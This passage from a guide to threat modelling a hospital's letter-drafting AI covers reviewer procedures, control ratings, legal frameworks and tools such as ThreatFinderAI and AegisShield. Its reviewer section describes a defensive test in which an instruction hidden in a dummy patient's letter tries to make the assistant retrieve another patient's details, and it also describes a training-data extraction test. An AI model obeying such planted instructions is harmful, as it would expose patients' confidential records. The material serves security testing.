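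### A reviewer's procedure

The reviewer starts by following one real letter from collection to deletion. At each stop, they ask to see the letter or a record of it, because a description shows only where the letter should be. The findings in the table are invented.

| Stop | What the reviewer asks to see | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Export store | The letter, and a record of who exported it and when | As on the map |
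| Training cluster | The training runs that used the letter, with their checkpoints | One run left checkpoints from before the hospital removed identifiers |
| Fine-tuned weights | The version in use and the training set behind it | As on the map |
| Retrieval index | The letter's passages | As on the map |
| Prompts and outputs | A new request that retrieves the letter, and the resulting draft | As on the map |
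| Logs | The entry for an older request that retrieved the letter | The text is gone after thirty days, as planned |
| Backups | Last month's backup of the logs | The deleted text is still there |

The old checkpoints undermine the medium rating that the analyst gave the removal of identifiers (C2) against a copied checkpoint (V3), because that rating depended on the hospital destroying every checkpoint from before the cleaning. The map doesn't show the backup. The backup probably doesn't help the support worker in V4, who can't search backups, but a backup administrator could read months of requests that everyone else believes are gone.

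To test deletion, the reviewer can ask staff to delete a dummy patient's letter and then recheck the same places along the letter's path. Traces of the letter will remain in the model's weights until the next retraining, so the hospital also needs a record of which letters were used to train each version.

Next, the reviewer checks that every location has at least one attack vector or a stated reason for having none. All six locations on the hospital's map pass, but the backup, which is not on the map, has neither. One vector per location is a low standard, so it helps to check the map's access column too. Labellers can read full letters in the export store, but V1 covers only a thief with an engineer's password. Neither the list of vectors nor the list of discarded vectors includes a labeller who photographs the screen.

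Each of the eleven effectiveness ratings and fourteen dashes in the hospital's table of controls is a claim. The reviewer can start with the ratings that the choice of controls depends on.

| Rating | Evidence so far | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (multifactor authentication): high on V1 | Measurements of Microsoft business accounts | A list of accounts that can still log in without it |
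| C2 (removal of identifiers and duplicates): medium on V2 | Error rates on other hospitals' notes | An extraction test on the hospital's own model |
| C4 (per-patient access check): high on V5 | An argument from its design | An attempt to get around it |
| C5 (log redaction and deletion): medium on V4 | The analyst's judgement | A count of the names left in a sample of redacted logs |

A rating that rests on judgement may be right, but the threat model should say that it is a judgement.

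Finally, the reviewer tests two vectors. V5 is a good choice because only one control, C4, stops it. In one dummy patient's letter, the reviewer hides an instruction to look up another dummy patient, then asks the assistant for a draft. If the other patient's details don't appear, the model may have ignored the instruction, so the result doesn't show that C4 works. The reviewer should also send the forbidden request straight to the search service, and try it in other forms, such as with a name in place of a patient number.

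For V2, the reviewer could draw 100 letters at random from the training set, give the model the opening of each and see whether it continues with anything specific to the patient. Suppose it never does. If 3% of all the letters were open to this attack, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

A clean result is therefore still compatible with up to about 1,200 exposed letters out of 40,000. A sample of 1,000 lowers that limit to about 120, and a script can run the larger test overnight. Neither sample shows whether a cleverer attack than the reviewer's would succeed.

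### Signs of a poor threat model

A long threat model is more often a bad sign than a good one. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, warns that "huge tables of hundreds of threats are simply hard to absorb". It advises choosing the most relevant threats and ranking them by priority, so that a reader who stops early has still seen the worst. W3C wrote the guide for people who design web standards, but a hospital manager with twenty minutes to read a threat model would also struggle to absorb a table that long.

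Vague entries are another sign. Nobody can test "patient data could leak", but V4 is testable because it names a person, a search and a program. Other signs are an empty list of discarded vectors, high ratings for every control the organisation already owns, and a document older than the AI model now in use. A reviewer can ask which decision the threat model changed. If nobody can name one, the team probably wrote it to satisfy an auditor.

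### Events that should reopen it

W3C calls threat models living documents, which need updating whenever somebody changes or adds to a system's functions. With machine learning, the model's behaviour can change while the functions stay the same. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn in the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that even small changes to an AI system may bring risks that nobody can know in advance. Often the only way to identify these risks is to make the change and test the result.

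| Event | What the invented hospital should recheck |
|---|---|
| A new data source, such as letters from family doctors | Who can add to it, and whether poisoning by outsiders still belongs among the discarded vectors |
| Retraining | Which letters went in, whether old checkpoints are gone, and the extraction test for V2 |
| A new tool for the assistant, such as e-mail | What the tool can read and write, and whether a hidden instruction could now send a letter out |
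| A new supplier, or a new version of the supplier's model | The written assumptions about what an attacker could have done before delivery |
| A published attack | Whether anyone has the access that the attack needs |
| An incident, at the hospital or elsewhere | Which vector it used, and the ratings of the controls that it got past |

A hospital that retrains its model monthly couldn't realistically do a full review each time. It could instead run the three checks in the table's retraining row, which might take a day, and keep the full review for larger events and a fixed date each year. The fixed date matters because some changes are gradual, such as permissions that grow a little each time somebody joins the team.

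Somebody has to watch for newly published attacks. Megas and colleagues note that new ways to inject prompts or get around a model's rules are more likely to appear in AI research papers than in the usual security bulletins, so a hospital that reads only the bulletins would hear of them late.

Incident guidance for AI is still at an early stage. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and write related guidance on incidents involving training data, models and agents. It also plans to examine what logging and provenance records investigators need. Until that guidance is available, the hospital has to decide for itself which records it would want after a leak. The need to keep records conflicts with C5, which deletes the text of the logs after thirty days.

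### What to write down for the next team

W3C recommends giving each component in a diagram a short, unique identifier and describing it in an accompanying dictionary. The hospital's labels identify vectors and controls in the same way. When the search service changes, an engineer can trace location 4 to V5 and V5 to C4, and leave the rest alone. The hospital should never reuse an old label for a new vector, because last year's test results would then seem to apply to the new vector.

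The next team also needs:

- the versions of the model, the training set and the index that the threat model covers
- the assumptions about suppliers, with reasons
- the discarded vectors, with reasons
- the evidence for each rating, including tests that failed
- the response to each threat, which in W3C's scheme is to eliminate it, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or accept it
- the name of the person who accepted each remaining risk
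- the events that should reopen the document

The finished threat model describes the hospital's weak points, so the hospital should give it its own access rules and keep it out of the project folder.

### Law and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must deal with data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must also suit the risks, which is hard to demonstrate without a written account of those risks, although the article doesn't mention threat modelling. The Act separately requires technical documentation that covers the security measures.

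These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A program that only drafts letters may fall into neither group, but a hospital in the EU should get legal advice before relying on that.

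The UK government published its voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and an implementation guide on 31 January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* (2025). Under provision 3.1, developers and operators "shall analyse threats", though this binds only organisations that claim to follow the code. Their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI and include regular reviews and updates.

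A data-centric threat model is well suited to the code's demands for evidence. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists an audit trail among developers' tasks and says that both developers and operators should involve data custodians. Organisations must also assess an outside provider before working with it. The hospital's map, its reasons for discarding vectors and its written assumptions about the model's supplier would do much to meet these requirements. For lists of attacks, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and several lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guides.

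The UK code has since become part of the basis for a European standard. In April 2025 the standards body ETSI (2025) published a technical specification with 13 principles, expanded into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track across five phases of a system's life. In December it published a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* reports that the UK government intended to update its code to match the final standard.

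Under some European laws, a company that follows a standard officially listed by the EU is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. A European standard doesn't carry that presumption automatically. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. That suggests the standard isn't a recognised way to meet Article 15, although following it could still produce useful evidence.

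NIST's Cyber AI Profile is further from completion. It applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes for organisations, to AI. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. In mid-November, the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

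Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. For organisations securing their own AI systems, an inventory of data gets a 1. They want the inventory to include provenance, the consent and use agreements that travel with the data, and changes that training software makes to the data in memory, which an ordinary list of files would miss. The consent entries would also help with SP 800-154's weakness on privacy, since they record what patients agreed to. Identifying threats and recording their likelihood and impact also get a 1. Using those records to decide which risks to deal with first gets only a 3, with a note that standard practice applies, so the draft is of little help with the scoring problems in step 4.

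### ThreatFinderAI's trial

Software can automate part of the search for threats. In ThreatFinderAI, whose loss simulation is described in the scoring section, the user chooses a key asset and a security objective, then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool reads the symbols from the drawing and looks up matching threats in a graph that combines catalogues from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. It then selects the threats that concern the key asset, and the user decides which to keep.

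Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a real project, a platform on which researchers would share clinical data and train models. Four experts first built a threat model by hand and found 44 threats. Two were conventional security specialists, one knew AI security and one was a data scientist. The tool's graph contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found.

Seven people without security expertise then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist. The pharmacist did so despite having little understanding of AI and struggling to identify the assets.

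The participants also rated the tool on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged about 62, which the researchers call acceptable. The four who found everything gave it an average of 71, and the other three gave it an average of 50. With so few people, the difference could be chance, or those who found the tool easier to use may have done better with it.

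The graph already held every threat on the experts' list, so the participants had to recognise threats, not think of them. That helps beginners, but the trial can't show that the tool finds threats experts miss. The graph's 52 other threats might be irrelevant to the platform, or some might be real threats that the experts overlooked. No comparison group worked from a plain list of the same 96 threats, so it is unclear how much the drawing and the automatic search contributed. The researchers acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant suggestions and that the result needs further analysis, by security experts or with other tools.

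### Threat models written by language models

A language model can describe a threat to a particular system in full sentences, whereas a catalogue offers only a general entry. AegisShield, a tool that Grofsky (2025) developed for small organisations without security staff, uses a generative model to produce STRIDE threats. It adds current information about known software flaws and links each threat to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques used in conventional cyberattacks. It also produces attack trees, suggested defences and DREAD risk scores.

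Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 published case studies. The generated threats were significantly less complex than the experts' and significantly similar to them in meaning. The tool matched 85.4% of threats to an ATT&CK technique.

None of these three measures captures accuracy as researchers assessed it in the STRIDE experiments, by counting correct, false and overlooked threats. "Complexity" means how hard the text is to read. Clear wording helps people with little training, but a false threat can also be clearly worded. A match in ATT&CK shows that attackers use such a technique somewhere, but it may not work on the system being modelled.

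The measure of meaning is cosine similarity. A program converts two texts into embeddings, a and b, and calculates

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject tend to score highly even when they disagree. "Support staff can read names in the logs" and "support staff can't read names in the logs" would probably score close to 1, though only one of them is a threat. The tool also produced about 33 threats for every one by an expert, and with so many attempts, some close matches are to be expected.

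A hospital could run a more informative test of its own. An engineer would give a language model the map of locations, without the list of vectors, and ask it to list attacks on confidentiality. Someone who hadn't seen the model's answers would prepare the reference list, which should include the labeller and the backup that the reviewer found. The engineer could then calculate precision and recall and record the kinds of error, such as components that the hospital doesn't have, one threat repeated in different words, or general warnings with no source, content or processor. Users of ASTRIDE, the tool for AI agents, would need a similar test, because its developers reported no accuracy figures.

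NIST is cautious about using generative AI for a related task, measuring an organisation's progress against the Cybersecurity Framework. It published a draft guide to this in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, the draft stresses that its sample prompts are not an assessment method and that qualified people should always review the output. It also advises organisations to check a tool's settings for data retention, training and access before submitting anything sensitive. A map of where patients' letters are held, with the names of the people who can read them, is sensitive, so the hospital would do better to use a model on its own machines.

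### Software for the SP 800-154 steps

AegisShield and ASTRIDE are built around STRIDE, so neither follows the four steps of SP 800-154. Grofsky cites SP 800-154 as one of the standards that emphasise threat modelling, although it is still a draft.

ThreatFinderAI comes closest to following the NIST draft. Its user chooses data and an objective, as in step 1, and the tool then suggests threats and controls, as in steps 2 and 3. It departs from the draft in step 4, where it estimates the losses that remain after the controls instead of scoring each control against each vector. It also covers only the assets that somebody has drawn, so it can't look up threats to checkpoints or backups that the user leaves out.

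A spreadsheet is enough for most teams. One sheet can list the locations, another the vectors and the location each one attacks, and a third the controls with their ratings, drawbacks and evidence. A formula can calculate the scores and update them when the point values change, so the sensitivity tests take almost no extra work. Tracing derived data is harder to automate because somebody who knows the pipeline still has to identify what each program writes.
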